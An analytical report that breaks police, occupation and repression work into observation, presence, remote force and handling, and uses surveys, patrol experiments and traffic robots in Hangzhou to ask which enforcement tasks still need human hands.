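# Which police, occupation and repression tasks need human hands, and which need only presence or force

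## What enforcers do, and four ways of acting on people

An enforcer is a person who imposes a state's or an occupier's orders on others, such as a police officer, soldier, prison guard or militia member. For most of history, little could stand in for enforcers except walls, locks and dogs. In the past two decades, armies and police forces have added drones, networked sensors, remote weapons and ground robots, which are uncrewed vehicles on wheels, tracks or legs that a distant operator usually steers. These machines already do some of the work, but other parts still seem to need someone who can grab an arm or lift a man off the floor. To tell which parts need a person, we have to ask what each task physically requires.

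A ruler who governs through enforcers has to keep them willing, because they can refuse orders, desert or change sides. He would not need their cooperation if machines could do all of their work, but if some of it still needs human hands, the people who do that work keep some power to refuse him.

Enforcers' work divides into eight functions. All eight occur in ordinary policing, military occupation and political repression, though their purposes and legal limits differ widely.

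| Function | Policing | Occupation | Repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | An officer tails a suspected burglar's car | Soldiers observe a road from a rooftop post | Plain-clothes agents note who visits a dissident |
| Deterring | A marked car parks outside a bar at closing time | An armoured patrol drives through a town every evening | Security men stand at the door of a union office |
| Dispersing | Officers clear a street after a football match | Troops break up a gathering held in breach of curfew | Riot police drive a march off a square |
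| Blocking | Officers close the road around a crime scene | Soldiers run a checkpoint on a bridge | A cordon keeps marchers away from parliament |
| Arresting | A detective takes in a robbery suspect | Soldiers seize a suspected insurgent at home | Agents detain a newspaper editor |
| Searching | An officer pats a man down for a knife | Troops go through a house for rifles | Secret police empty a writer's desk |
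| Guarding | A custody officer minds the cells overnight | Sentries hold detainees in a camp | Warders keep political prisoners |
| Escorting | Two officers drive a defendant to court | A convoy moves detainees to the rear | Guards march convicts from a train to a labour camp |

In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari divide police work differently, into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing (patrols and other work meant to prevent crime). They argue that it makes little sense to evaluate police robots in the abstract, and that each function has to be judged separately. The same argument applies to armies and prisons. But their categories follow the purposes of police work, and the same purpose can involve different physical tasks. Officers may only need to look around on one emergency call, and have to carry somebody out of a building on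 the next. Deciding which work needs human hands therefore requires dividing it by physical task.

### Observation, presence, remote force, handling

Even the eight functions are too coarse for that, because an enforcer can act on people in four different ways. Observation is finding, identifying and following people without intervening. Presence is being visibly able to act, so that people change their behaviour without being touched or harmed. Remote force is hurting, irritating or killing people from a distance. It includes rifles and also less-lethal weapons such as tear gas and sponge rounds, which are meant to hurt or incapacitate but can kill. Handling is physically manipulating a person or an object, such as by gripping, cuffing, lifting, patting down, opening or carrying.

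One function usually combines several of these ways of acting. On 6 September 2025 hundreds of people sat or stood in Parliament Square in London with placards supporting Palestine Action, a group the British government had banned as a terrorist organisation. Before officers could arrest anyone for a placard, somebody had to read it. According to Middle East Eye (2025), police surrounded the protesters, used batons to disperse people, and carried those they arrested one by one to waiting vans, with an officer holding each limb. The operation therefore involved observation, presence and handling. The batons are harder to classify. An officer swinging one stands within arm's reach but grips nobody, and the blow, like gas, hurts people until they move themselves, so this report treats it as closer to remote force.

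The most important distinction here comes from *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling separates brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, he notes, while the power to hurt needs a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt succeeds best when held in reserve, and then only if the victim knows what behaviour is wanted of him and expects that obeying will spare him.

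Presence works only by coercion, so it does nothing to a person who does not care. Handling can be pure brute force, as when two guards drag a man along a corridor. Remote force can be brute force or coercion, depending on whether the shot is meant to remove someone or to frighten the rest. As brute force, though, it can do only a few things. Schelling reckons that almost anything beyond exclusion, expulsion or extermination requires the victim to do something himself. A gun can kill a man or keep him out of a building, but it cannot put him in a cell unless he cooperates.

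### When the target does the work

Schelling gives the example of unarmed combat, in which blows can disable a man but cannot get him to jail unless he does some of the work himself. Police use holds known as "come-alongs" to make him do it, threatening pain and relieving it for as long as he keeps walking. They are one case of forced self-handling, in which a person under threat does what an enforcer would otherwise do by hand. He walks to the van, turns out his pockets or opens his front door. It makes no physical difference whether the threat comes from a soldier two metres away or from a weapon whose operator is in another town, as long as the person believes it.

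A threat can therefore replace hands only while the target chooses to obey. Some people cannot obey because they are unconscious or very drunk, or do not understand the language of the order, and others refuse. Passive resistance means refusing to move or obey without attacking anyone, for example by sitting down or going limp. The model rules for American police in Stanford Law School's *First Amendment Activity and Crowd Management Policy* (2025) add that the person does not try to flee. Police Chief Magazine's *Police Use of Force* notes that Mohandas Gandhi and Martin Luther King used the technique effectively. It puts police chiefs in a difficult position because the public abhors police brutality and lawsuits over excessive force often follow.

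Its physical effect is simpler. The resister withdraws the effort that the threat was meant to extract, so the enforcer has to do the work. Advice to officers in Police Magazine, an American trade publication, is to do for the arrested person what he will not do himself, whether that is putting his hands behind his back or getting to the car. The Independent reported that many people at a London protest in support of Palestine Action went limp and police had to haul them away. Schelling's remark about jail therefore holds for one man trying to bring in another, but a team can get round it. With one officer to each limb, as in Parliament Square, moving one person takes four officers. The Journal (2025) reported 890 arrests there that day, out of about 1,500 people taking part. Not all of those arrested were necessarily carried. The police said protesters had punched and kicked officers, a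 claim the organisers called "astonishing".

Pain holds fall between threatening people and lifting them. In 2015 Shela Linton joined a sit-in at the Vermont State House and refused to leave at closing time. *The Supreme Court Update* (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sergeant Jacob Zorn told her to stand and warned that he would eventually have to use force. When she still refused, he put her arm behind her back in a wristlock. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* (2026) describes the technique as known to be painful. A wristlock is both handling and coercion, because the enforcer grips the person's body and the pain presses them to get up to relieve it. The enforcer must be close enough to take hold of the wrist.

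### Bittner and the capacity to use force on the spot

The best-known theory of the police also starts from refusal. In *Florence Nightingale in Pursuit of Willie Sutton* (1974), the sociologist Egon Bittner asked what police give a society that it would otherwise lack. He answered that they impose provisional solutions to emergencies of every kind, on the spot, without having to defer to opposition.

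Bittner argues the point with the example of a patrol officer directing traffic. The officer will leave the junction at once to chase an assailant and, with a little hesitation, to pull a drowning person from the water or clear a crowd that is holding up an ambulance. He will scarcely look up if told that a used-car dealer is turning back an odometer, although that is a crime and the drowning is not. So the criminal law cannot explain his choices. The urgent cases all need an immediate response, and someone may have to be overpowered before they end. Bittner defines the police officer as the only person equipped, entitled and required to deal with every situation in which force may have to be used.

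He insists that police work consists of coping with problems in which force may be needed. He does not claim that officers usually use force, and how often they touch anyone is a separate, empirical question. He also concedes that superiors give officers many chores unrelated to force. But an officer who has taken up a problem does not retreat from it, and the people the officer deals with know this and behave accordingly.

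Jobard, in *Conceptualizing of Police*, traces the concept of police now used in social science mainly to Bittner. A standing objection to Bittner's definition is that gangsters also coerce people on the spot. This is a serious problem for a definition of legitimate police, and Bittner relies on the officer's entitlement to coerce to answer it. The objection matters little here, because a militia or an occupying army may do the physical work he describes without any entitlement that the population recognises. A more important limit is that he was writing about American city police, whom residents mostly call themselves, whereas people in an occupied town do not call the soldiers who search it.

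His account sets a harder standard for machines than a list of visible acts would. A drone with a loudspeaker can tell a man to leave a doorway just as a patrol officer can. If he refuses, the officer can take him by the arm, while the drone's operator can repeat the order, hurt him if the drone is armed, or send people.

### Five questions for each function

The answers to five questions determine how much of a function machines can take over. These answers vary from case to case, even within a single function.

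1. Must a body or an object be moved? Watching a street moves nothing. An arrest has to end with a body somewhere else, and a search usually means that someone opens a drawer or a bag.

2. Does the target comply? If he does, forced self-handling may supply all the movement the task needs, and a voice with a credible threat behind it is enough. If he fights, runs or goes limp, something has to act on his body.

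3. Must the target stay alive and unhurt? In July 2016 police in Dallas ended a standoff with a gunman who had killed five officers by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, calls it the first deliberate use by American police of a robot armed with deadly force. The machine was remotely operated, which is to say that a human steered it from a distance. It stopped the gunman, and by its nature it could not have delivered a prisoner to court.

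4. Must one person be singled out? Tear gas drifts over everyone on a square, which suits the purpose of emptying it. It cannot pick out the one person named in a warrant and bring him in. Of the arrests in Parliament Square, The Journal counted 857 for showing support for a banned group, and each of those required officers to take a particular person away.

5. How long must the effect last? Sending a crowd home for the evening takes minutes. Holding a prisoner for ten years means a decade of doors, meals and illnesses. Threats and barriers also age differently, because a locked door holds a prisoner who has stopped being afraid and a threat does not. Schelling makes a related point about jail, which can be forcible restraint or a threatened privation. As restraint, its success shows in how many offenders are behind bars, and as a threat in how few need to be.

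### A traffic stop, step by step

The table follows an ordinary traffic stop from the first sighting of a car to the arrest of its driver. Most of the early steps depend on the driver's cooperation.

| Step | Way of acting | Does the enforcer need hands? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer sees a car run a red light and reads its plate | Observation | No |
| He switches on lights and siren, and the driver pulls over | Presence | No: the driver does the stopping |
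| He questions the driver | Presence | No |
| The driver produces his licence | Presence, with forced self-handling | No, if the driver holds it up to be read |
| The officer checks the licence against records | Observation | No |
| He issues a fine and the driver leaves | Presence | No: the fine can go by post |
| Or he orders the driver out of the car | Presence, with forced self-handling | Only if the driver refuses or cannot get out |
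| He pats the driver down | Handling | Yes |
| He searches the car | Handling | Yes, to open bags and compartments |
| He handcuffs the driver and puts him in the police car | Handling | Yes for the cuffs; a willing driver can walk |
| Someone removes the driver's car | Handling | Yes, to drive it or hitch it to a tow truck |

In a traffic stop that ends with a fine, only the driver needs to use their hands. Machines already do parts of this work. Isaacs and colleagues mention a Chinese road patrol robot that identifies moving violations and the drivers responsible. Joh imagined an autonomous police vehicle (one that chooses its own actions once started) briefly detaining a suspicious person so that an officer miles away could question him. The questioning would need no hands, but keeping an unwilling person there is harder, and she has to imagine more machines for that, such as a swarm of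 small robots using force to stop him from fleeing.

A routine traffic stop can turn physical when the driver is told to get out. In a case before the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, a driver named Rice refused to hand over his licence and asked for the officer's supervisor because he believed there was no reason to stop him, according to Courthouse News' *Passive Resistance*. He also refused to leave the car. PORAC LDF's *Non-Trivial Force Found Unlawful Against Person Engaged in Passive Resistance*, a case note from a legal defence fund for police officers, reports that he said "please" and "ma'am" and did not shout, threaten anyone or try to flee. Officers threw him face-first to the pavement. The judges likened him to a protester who simply refuses to stand, and ruled that a jury could find his resistance passive and that the officers had no immunity from his claim of excessive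 force. In Linton's case, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the officer in March 2026 because the lower court had identified no earlier case that found a routine wristlock after a warning unconstitutional in itself, according to SCOTUSblog's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026). The courts thus treated the takedown and the wristlock differently, but in both cases a person would not get up and officers used their hands to move them.

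Officers also use their hands when a task does not require it. Bittner noticed that police often handcuff people whose appearance in court is not in doubt, as a symbolic show of force. A count of how often officers touch people will therefore include some unnecessary contact.

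## How often enforcement work involves touching anyone

American police use force on few of the people they deal with, even counting needless handcuffing. Every few years, the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of residents about their contacts with the police. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) estimates that 49.2 million people aged 16 or over, about 19% of that population, had contact with the police in a twelve-month period. About 748,800 of them, or 1.5%, experienced nonfatal force or the threat of it, down from 1.9% in 2020.

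That 1.5% is an awkward measure of touching because the category covers threats and pointed guns as well as handcuffing, pushing, grabbing, hitting, kicking, pepper spray, electroshock weapons and gunfire. It includes people threatened with a pistol but not touched, and would normally leave out people whom officers pat down and release, or drunk people whom they lift onto a stretcher.

The bureau has more detailed figures for the 22.9 million people whose latest contact began with the police or with a traffic accident. Officers handcuffed 1.8% of them, pushed, grabbed, hit or kicked 0.6%, threatened 0.5% with force, and used a weapon or some other force on 0.2%. Most of what the survey counts as force is therefore handcuffing. Only 0.2% of respondents said they had done anything physical themselves, such as trying to get away or resisting the cuffs. Taken at face value, these figures mean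 police handcuffed about nine people for every one who resisted, and many of those handcuffed might have got into the car on an order alone. But people may be reluctant to admit resisting, and the survey may have missed those who fought hardest because they were in jail.

Outcomes of stops show a similar pattern. The table gives the most serious thing that happened to people whose latest contact was a stop.

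| Most serious outcome, 2022 | Drivers in traffic stops | People stopped on the street or in a parked vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement action | 8.9% | 78.4% |
| Warning | 44.3% | 14.0% |
| Ticket | 42.7% | 2.2% |
| Search or arrest | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The searches and arrests in the last row need hands, though not always on a person, because searching only the car also counts. A larger share of street stops lead to a search or arrest, but traffic stops are so much more common that they account for about 400,000 searches or arrests, compared with about 95,000 from street stops. During traffic stops, police searched or arrested 8.6% of Black drivers and 3.1% of white drivers.

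The people police are most likely to handle are the hardest for a household survey to reach. The sample leaves out homeless people and people in prisons, jails, hospitals and military barracks. Killings by police are missing too, because the victims cannot be interviewed. Tapp and Davis put the overall response rate at about 47%. The bureau's checks found no sign that nonresponse distorted the main estimates, but they cannot correct for people who were never eligible for the survey.

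The figures also don't apply well to military occupations. In the United States, more people contact the police (29.7 million in 2022) than are contacted by them (20.3 million), and 86% of those who initiated their latest contact were satisfied with the response. Where soldiers run a town against its residents' will, few contacts would be that friendly. It isn't obvious whether the rate of touching would be higher or lower. Mass arrests would raise it, but people frightened enough to obey at once might rarely need to be touched.

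### What observers saw from the patrol car

A second kind of evidence, direct observation, does not rely on anyone's memory. In the summer of 1977, researchers rode with patrol officers from 24 departments around Rochester, St. Louis and Tampa–St. Petersburg. They observed 15 shifts in each of 60 residential neighbourhoods and recorded 5,688 encounters between officers and the public. Gordon Whitaker described the results in Police Studies (1982). Officers used force in about 5% of encounters, usually by handcuffing someone or taking a suspect by the arm. They used or threatened force in about 14%, and made an arrest in about 5%.

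Both studies found that force was rare. The observers recorded it in 5% of encounters, more than three times the survey's 1.5%, but the two rates measure different things. The observers counted encounters rather than people, and an officer may grab only one of several people in an encounter. Observers also record minor contact, such as a hand on the arm, that people may not think to mention to an interviewer, and they see homeless people, whom a household survey can miss. The studies were done 45 years apart.

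The observers also recorded when officers helped people, which force statistics leave out. Officers gave physical help in more than 10% of encounters and medical help in about 2%. Physical help includes pushing a stalled car as well as steadying an old man on the stairs, so these figures don't measure how often officers touched people either. But they suggest that officers may have used their hands to help people more often than to subdue them.

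Officers spent most of a shift dealing with nobody. In an average eight hours, they spent 214 minutes driving around on patrol, 128 on encounters, 68 on paperwork and other duties, and 65 on meals and personal business. They had about six encounters per shift and used force in one of every 20, or roughly once in three shifts. They made arrests at about the same rate, but this varied a lot by neighbourhood. In two neighbourhoods the observers saw 13 arrests in 15 shifts, and in six others they saw only one. Whitaker also cites a count from Washington, D.C., where 46% of all sworn officers made no arrest in 1974.

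Whitaker's numbers cover patrol officers in residential areas. Patrol divisions are the largest part of police departments and account for nearly half of the staff, according to NICJR (2025), an American group that campaigns for police reform. The numbers don't include riot squads, warrant teams or jail staff, whose jobs involve physically handling people.

### Why calls and hours give different pictures

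Newer studies use dispatch records, which log each call, when officers responded and when they finished. Most of this work appeared after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, when Americans were debating which police duties other services could take over. *How Do the Police Actually Spend Their Time?* (Asher and Horwitz, 2020) covers ten agencies that publish such data. Homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault made up around 1% of calls in the first months of 2020. In the three places with usable times, these crimes took up a larger share of officers' time than of calls: 4% in New Orleans, 4.1% in Montgomery County, Maryland, and 3.7% in Sacramento.

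In *Can We Really Defund the Police?*, Lum, Koper and Wu used a larger set of records, from nine unnamed agencies. TIME puts the total at about 4.3 million calls from 2016 and 2017. They sorted the calls into 14 types and measured how long officers spent at the scene. According to Fitzpatrick's *Shifting Police Functions* (2021), mental-health and medical calls made up 0.5% to 5.3% of the total, depending on the agency, and took 5.5% of officers' time on average. The Council on Criminal Justice puts mental-health calls alone at 2% of the time officers spend on calls. Though few, these calls matter here because a person in a crisis may be unable to follow an order.

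Langton, Ruiter and Verlaan (2022), in *Describing the scale and composition of calls for police service*, repeated the exercise for Detroit with open data on about 260,000 calls that the public made in 2019. Crime made up 44% of calls but 51% of the time on scene, because crime calls lasted 51 minutes on average, compared with an implied average of about 44 minutes for all calls. Complaints about disturbances and the like averaged about 31 minutes and made up 21% of calls but 15% of the time.

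Averages are misleading because a few calls last for hours. In Detroit, 15% of calls took up half of officers' time on scene, and 5% took up a quarter. Langton and colleagues suppose that these long calls are complex or life-threatening, or require officers to secure a scene.

How researchers count officers matters more for estimating how much of the work needs hands. Langton and colleagues, like Lum's team, timed each call from the first officer's arrival. If four officers carry a limp protester for half an hour, that method records half an hour, while adding up each officer's time gives two hours. Ratcliffe's 2021 study of Philadelphia, the model for the Detroit study, accounted for the number of officers, as did Fitzpatrick's analysis of Baltimore.

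| Study | Calls counted | Share of calls | Share of time | Time counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and Horwitz, 2020 | Serious violent crime | About 1% (ten agencies) | About 4% (three places) | From dispatch or first report until the incident closed |
| Langton and colleagues, Detroit 2019 | All crime | 44% | 51% | From first arrival to last departure |
| Ratcliffe, Philadelphia 2019 | All crime | 40% | 55% | From dispatch to close, for each officer |
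| Fitzpatrick, Baltimore 2019 | Violence, broadly defined | 12.6% | 17.5% | All officers on scene |

Baltimore's 17.5% is much higher than the 4% that Asher and Horwitz found, and Fitzpatrick attributes much of this kind of gap to differences in definitions. His violence category includes common assault, reports of an armed person and gunshot sensor alerts. He adds that the Baltimore police had not checked his figures.

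None of these studies recorded physical contact. They sort calls by subject, which is a poor guide to whether officers touch anyone. An officer may take a robbery report hours after the robber has gone, and a noise complaint may end with someone in handcuffs. Some of the most physical work is missing from the data. Langton and colleagues removed calls about transporting prisoners and executing warrants because they judged that the police had started them. The Detroit, Philadelphia and Baltimore figures also leave out work that officers begin themselves, including most traffic stops. In the neighbourhoods Whitaker studied, officers began 77% of traffic encounters, often without telling the dispatcher.

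### How exposed enforcers' jobs are to robots

Economists have tried to estimate which jobs machines could do, but their early estimates are little help in judging arrests. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2017 how likely computers were to take over each American occupation, and Webb used patents in 2019 to score jobs' exposure to robots. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) object in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that patents reflect older robots, which repeated programmed movements in orderly places such as factories.

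Their own index, published in October 2026, covers future robots that are more general. They defined 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and planning a route. A language model then scored how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. An occupation scores high if many robot capabilities relate to the abilities it relies on. Protective service, the job family that includes police, security guards, prison officers and firefighters, scores 0.34 standard deviations above the average occupation for robots and 0.33 below it for language-model software. It ranks seventh of 22 job families for robots, behind building maintenance (0.69) and far behind construction (1.12), but ahead of food preparation (0.22).

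Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound, since it ignores cost, law and whether any robot can do the work today, and they advise using it only to rank occupations. The 0.34 is therefore not a forecast that robots will soon arrest people. The index also suits enforcement badly. Spatial orientation, or knowing where you are, scores 11.75 out of a possible 16 for its connection to robot capabilities, while static strength, which people use to lift, push and carry, scores 3.51, a little below the average ability. A job's score therefore rises more for finding one's way around than for hauling bodies. The listed capability closest to handling people is "physical collaboration and assistance", which concerns people who want the help, and none covers overpowering someone who does not. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that the index treats each capability separately, whereas an arrest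 takes balance, grip, judgement and a sense of how hard one is pressing, all at once.

Other estimates from 2026 are based more closely on existing machines. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, in a study for the AI company Anthropic, rated whether already demonstrated robots can do each physical task in O*NET. The research group Epoch AI finds that autonomous robots reliably deliver food, move goods in warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, while most work that involves handling objects remains largely in the lab. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimates that up to 20% of American jobs are at high risk from automation over the next decade or two, notably in transport, logistics and manufacturing, according to eWeek's *Economists Warn*. Robots work best where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them, which police cannot do in a stranger's home before a raid.

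### Does rare mean dispensable?

Police may need their hands in two to five contacts out of 100. Machines that can watch, speak and threaten could take over the rest only if people still behaved as they do now when they knew that nobody could take hold of them.

Surveys of countries with working police forces can measure only the share of people who physically refuse today, when police can seize them. A ruler whose machines had no hands would have to deal with the share who would refuse if no one could seize them. In the American survey, about 0.2% of the 22.9 million people physically refused, or some 46,000. If the share without the threat of seizure were 5%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, more than a million would refuse.

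There are decent reasons to think *s* would stay close to *r*. Much police work is helping people who asked for help, which requires no threat. Many drivers stop for a flashing light out of habit, or because they think they ought to. A state can also punish people without touching them, by taking a fine out of their wages or cancelling a licence. And the threat behind an order could be a remotely operated gun, which frightens most people more than an officer's grip does.

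Guns are poorly suited to dealing with small acts of refusal. Few people would believe that the state will shoot them over a parking fine or a sit-in, and a ruler who did shoot would lose the witness, worker or prisoner he wanted. Enforcers who can seize people by hand can respond to a minor refusal without killing anyone, which keeps the threat believable. Someone who ignores a ticket gets a summons, someone who ignores the summons may face a warrant, and a warrant ends with officers at the door. Most people give in early because they know how it ends, as Bittner observed of people dealing with a patrol officer. If officers couldn't seize anyone at that last step, the first few people to refuse would find that nothing happened to them, and others would hear about it.

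The usual evidence doesn't settle how far *s* would rise, because experiments that change how many patrols people see leave the power to arrest in place. It seems clear enough that *s* would rise for one class of case, because when the state needs a particular person in a particular room and he won't go, it has to use hands to get him there.

Annual averages also hide days of organised refusal, like the one in Parliament Square. A ruler who feared an uprising would plan for such days, when thousands of people might sit down at once.

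A patrol officer attends all six encounters of a shift in person because nobody can tell beforehand which one will require physical contact. Since such contact is rare, a smaller group of people could wait for the calls that turned physical if cameras and remote operators handled the rest. They would arrive later than an officer who was already there, and a driver who refused to get out might be gone by then. The ruler would need fewer loyal enforcers, but each one could do him more damage by refusing orders.

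## Watching people and deterring them by being present

Enforcers could wait in reserve only if cameras and remote operators kept most people in line without them. Observation is the easiest part of this to automate. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes police networks of thousands or tens of thousands of cameras in cities like Chicago and New York. Software sorts the footage and flags anything unusual, such as a car in a shop's car park after closing time, so a department can monitor a large area without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of video.

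Software can only put a name to a face if it has a picture to compare it with. Tokson writes that checkpoint cameras in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government persecutes the Uyghur minority, match faces against photographs that police took at mandatory "health checks". Some Uyghurs also have to install apps that alert police if Arabic script or verses of the Quran appear on their phones. The people under surveillance did much of the physical work themselves by turning up, facing the camera and installing the app. This is forced self-handling, and presumably they complied because they expected police to come for them if they refused.

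### How presence deters

In the simplest form of deterrence theory, a person commits a crime if *g* > *p* × *c*, where *g* is the gain, *p* is the chance of punishment as he sees it, and *c* is how bad the punishment would be. Criminologists have mostly found that raising *p* deters more than raising *c*. An officer on a street corner raises *p* for everyone who notices him.

The officer can also step in. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, explain this through routine activity theory, which holds that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target with no capable guardian around. A guard outside a chemist's shop makes it harder to rob while he stands there, even for a masked robber who is sure nobody could trace him.

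An unguarded camera can deter people only through the threat of later punishment. Someone has to identify the offender from the image, find him and punish him. A speed camera does this without anyone touching the driver, because the car's owner gets a bill that the state can usually collect. If the penalty is prison, someone has to arrest the offender unless he turns himself in.

An officer's deterrent effect weakens after he leaves. A camera stays, but people can hide from it more easily than from a person who can follow them round a corner. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, mention Hong Kong protesters who used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to hinder cameras.

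### Experiments with patrols

Most experiments on police presence concern hot spots, the small areas where about half of a city's crime occurs. Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomized, with 78 tests of extra policing in such places. Researchers reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small but statistically significant, and smaller in the randomized studies. Crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding streets than to move into them, although a few recent studies found no effect, an increase in crime or some displacement. The review doesn't isolate the effect of presence, because it combines visible patrols with crackdowns and attempts to fix whatever attracted crime to a place.

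A trial in Peterborough, England, comes closer to separating presence from force. *"Soft" policing at hot spots* (Ariel, Weinborn and Sherman, 2016) tested patrols by police community support officers. These uniformed civilians carry no weapons or handcuffs and cannot make arrests, although they can issue fines for minor offences such as littering. The researchers identified the city's 72 worst hot spots and randomly chose 34 for extra foot patrols. For a year, one support officer at a time was supposed to visit each of the 34 for 15 minutes, three times a day, between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m. from Tuesday to Saturday. Trackers in police radios recorded where every officer in the city went.

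| | Extra patrols (34 places) | Control (38 places) |
|---|---|---|
| Support officers' time per place per day | 37 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Constables' time per place per day | 28 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Crimes, year before | 1,243 | 1,282 |
| Crimes, trial year | 1,044 | 1,147 |
| Change in crimes | −16.0% | −10.5% |
| Emergency calls, year before | 13,000 | 13,500 |
| Emergency calls, trial year | 5,939 | 6,912 |
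| Change in emergency calls | −54% | −49% |

In the study by Ariel and colleagues, extra patrols went with about 6% less crime. The patrolled places had 1,044 crimes, and would have had about 1,112 if they had followed the control trend. The paper's summary figure of 39% less crime compares how much crime fell in each group. The average place with extra patrols had 5.85 fewer crimes than the year before and the average control place had 3.55 fewer, and the gap between these falls is 39% of the larger one. Emergency calls roughly halved in both groups, so something other than the patrols must explain most of that fall.

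The standardised effect on crime was −0.189, close to the −0.184 that an earlier review found for hot-spot policing in general. The 95% confidence interval included zero (−0.653 to 0.27), so the trial alone can't show that the patrols worked. The main reason to believe they did is that the estimate agrees with dozens of other studies.

The patrols seem to have affected thefts more than fights. Thefts fell from 412 to 341 in the patrolled places and barely changed in the control places (393 to 384). Common assaults rose slightly in the patrolled places, from 183 to 189, and fell from 229 to 193 in the control places. These are small numbers, but they fit the theory, since a thief has more time to weigh the risk than someone in a fight.

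No assaults on support officers were reported in any of the hot spots that year. Ariel and colleagues think even a weak agent deters because he represents the whole police force. They describe his message as "I can summon many police officers instantly, and testify against you in court." This is an interpretation, and they acknowledge that they did not ask offenders what they were thinking.

The trial doesn't show that a machine without hands would do as well as a support officer. From a distance, support officers look almost the same as constables, so some people may have feared powers that the officers did not have. Constables also spent nearly half an hour a day in every hot spot. The support officers could not arrest anyone themselves, but they could radio colleagues who could.

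The patrols were also short, averaging eight minutes a visit. *Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away*, a randomized trial of foot patrols by Bedfordshire Police, based its design partly on a finding from Perth, Australia, that one patrol every three to four days substantially reduced the harm from crime. If so, people keep expecting an officer for some time after he has left. But the expectation needs renewing, and Ariel and colleagues cite several studies in which crime rose after police presence dropped sharply.

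### Robots on traffic duty in Hangzhou

Robots do a version of this work in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, where traffic police put 15 of them on duty around West Lake on 1 May 2026, in time for the holiday crowds. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, each robot is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels. Its arms make the standard traffic-police gestures in time with the signals. Its cameras and radar detect e-bike riders without helmets or with passengers, cars that stop over the line and pedestrians who cross against the light, and it then gives a spoken warning. SUPCON, which developed the robot, says it works autonomously from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., moving between set positions, while police can monitor and dispatch it from a central platform.

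SUPCON claims that the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings, which would be about 100 per robot per day. It also claims that they helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its questions. Even if the 40% is accurate, it is a change over time, so the season, the number of tourists or the human officers working alongside the robots might account for some of it. A proper test would assign robots to some junctions at random and compare them with junctions without robots, as Ariel and colleagues did with support officers.

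The robots can't arrest or even stop anyone. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, explains that a robot records the violation and sends the file to the traffic police's early warning centre, where a human decides what to do. The robot therefore deters riders both by being visible at the junction and by making a record that could lead to punishment later.

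SUPCON says nearly 50 of these robots are working in about eight cities and expects the number to approach 200 by the end of the year. Tokson describes other Chinese patrol robots that scan faces in public places for wanted people. When one finds a match, it follows the person until police arrive.

### Whether people obey a robot

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) summarises several laboratory studies of obedience to robots, which give mixed results. Agrawal and Williams found that people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like, but other experiments that varied how human a robot looked found no effect. Cormier and colleagues found that people protested more when a robot, rather than a person, told them to continue a tedious computer task. Jois and Wagner found that people were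 less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and might not accept that it had the authority to punish. One study found that people complied more with a robot that had greater authority than the experimenter, and another found the opposite.

These experiments are a poor guide to how people respond to police robots on the street, because the participants risk little by refusing. *A Matter of Height* (2025), for example, tested whether people comply more with a taller robot. Once participants believed the experiment was over, a short or a tall robot came in with a tablet and asked them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. Under the paper's definition, people comply only if they could have refused, so the experiment measured how well the robot persuades. A rider at a junction in Hangzhou knows that the robot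 there works for the police, and this might matter more than its height or voice.

McClurg's own experiment tested the opposite extreme, a person bent on violence. He had 150 men, mostly in their twenties, play an attacker in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the scene of a 1999 massacre. Participants who met a wheeled robot that moved into their path with lights, a siren and smoke had 46.6% fewer victims than those who met no robot. Much of the difference seems to have come from the smoke. Adding lights and a siren to a robot in the attacker's path had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.39), but adding smoke as well did (p = 0.003). In pilot tests, participants rarely noticed a robot that followed them at a distance unless it used smoke.

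The participants had instructions to shoot as many people as possible, so the study can't show whether the sight of a robot would deter anyone from attacking. It does suggest that signals alone do little against someone who has already decided to ignore them, whereas the smoke affected the attacker's vision regardless of what he thought of the robot.

### When nothing follows the warning

People lose nothing by ignoring a warning unless something might follow it. Ariel and colleagues point out that if an offender thinks an officer won't act, it makes little difference how often or how long the officer is there.

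A rough model gives some idea of how fast people would learn that warnings lead to nothing. Suppose riding without a helmet is worth 5 yuan a trip to an e-bike rider, and the fine is 50 yuan. He wears the helmet as long as he thinks the chance of a fine is at least one in ten. He starts out guessing one in five, about as firmly as if he had seen five riders break the rule and one of them fined. Each warning that leads to nothing counts as another unpunished case, so his estimate after *n* such warnings is 1/(5 + *n*), and he stops wearing the helmet after the sixth.

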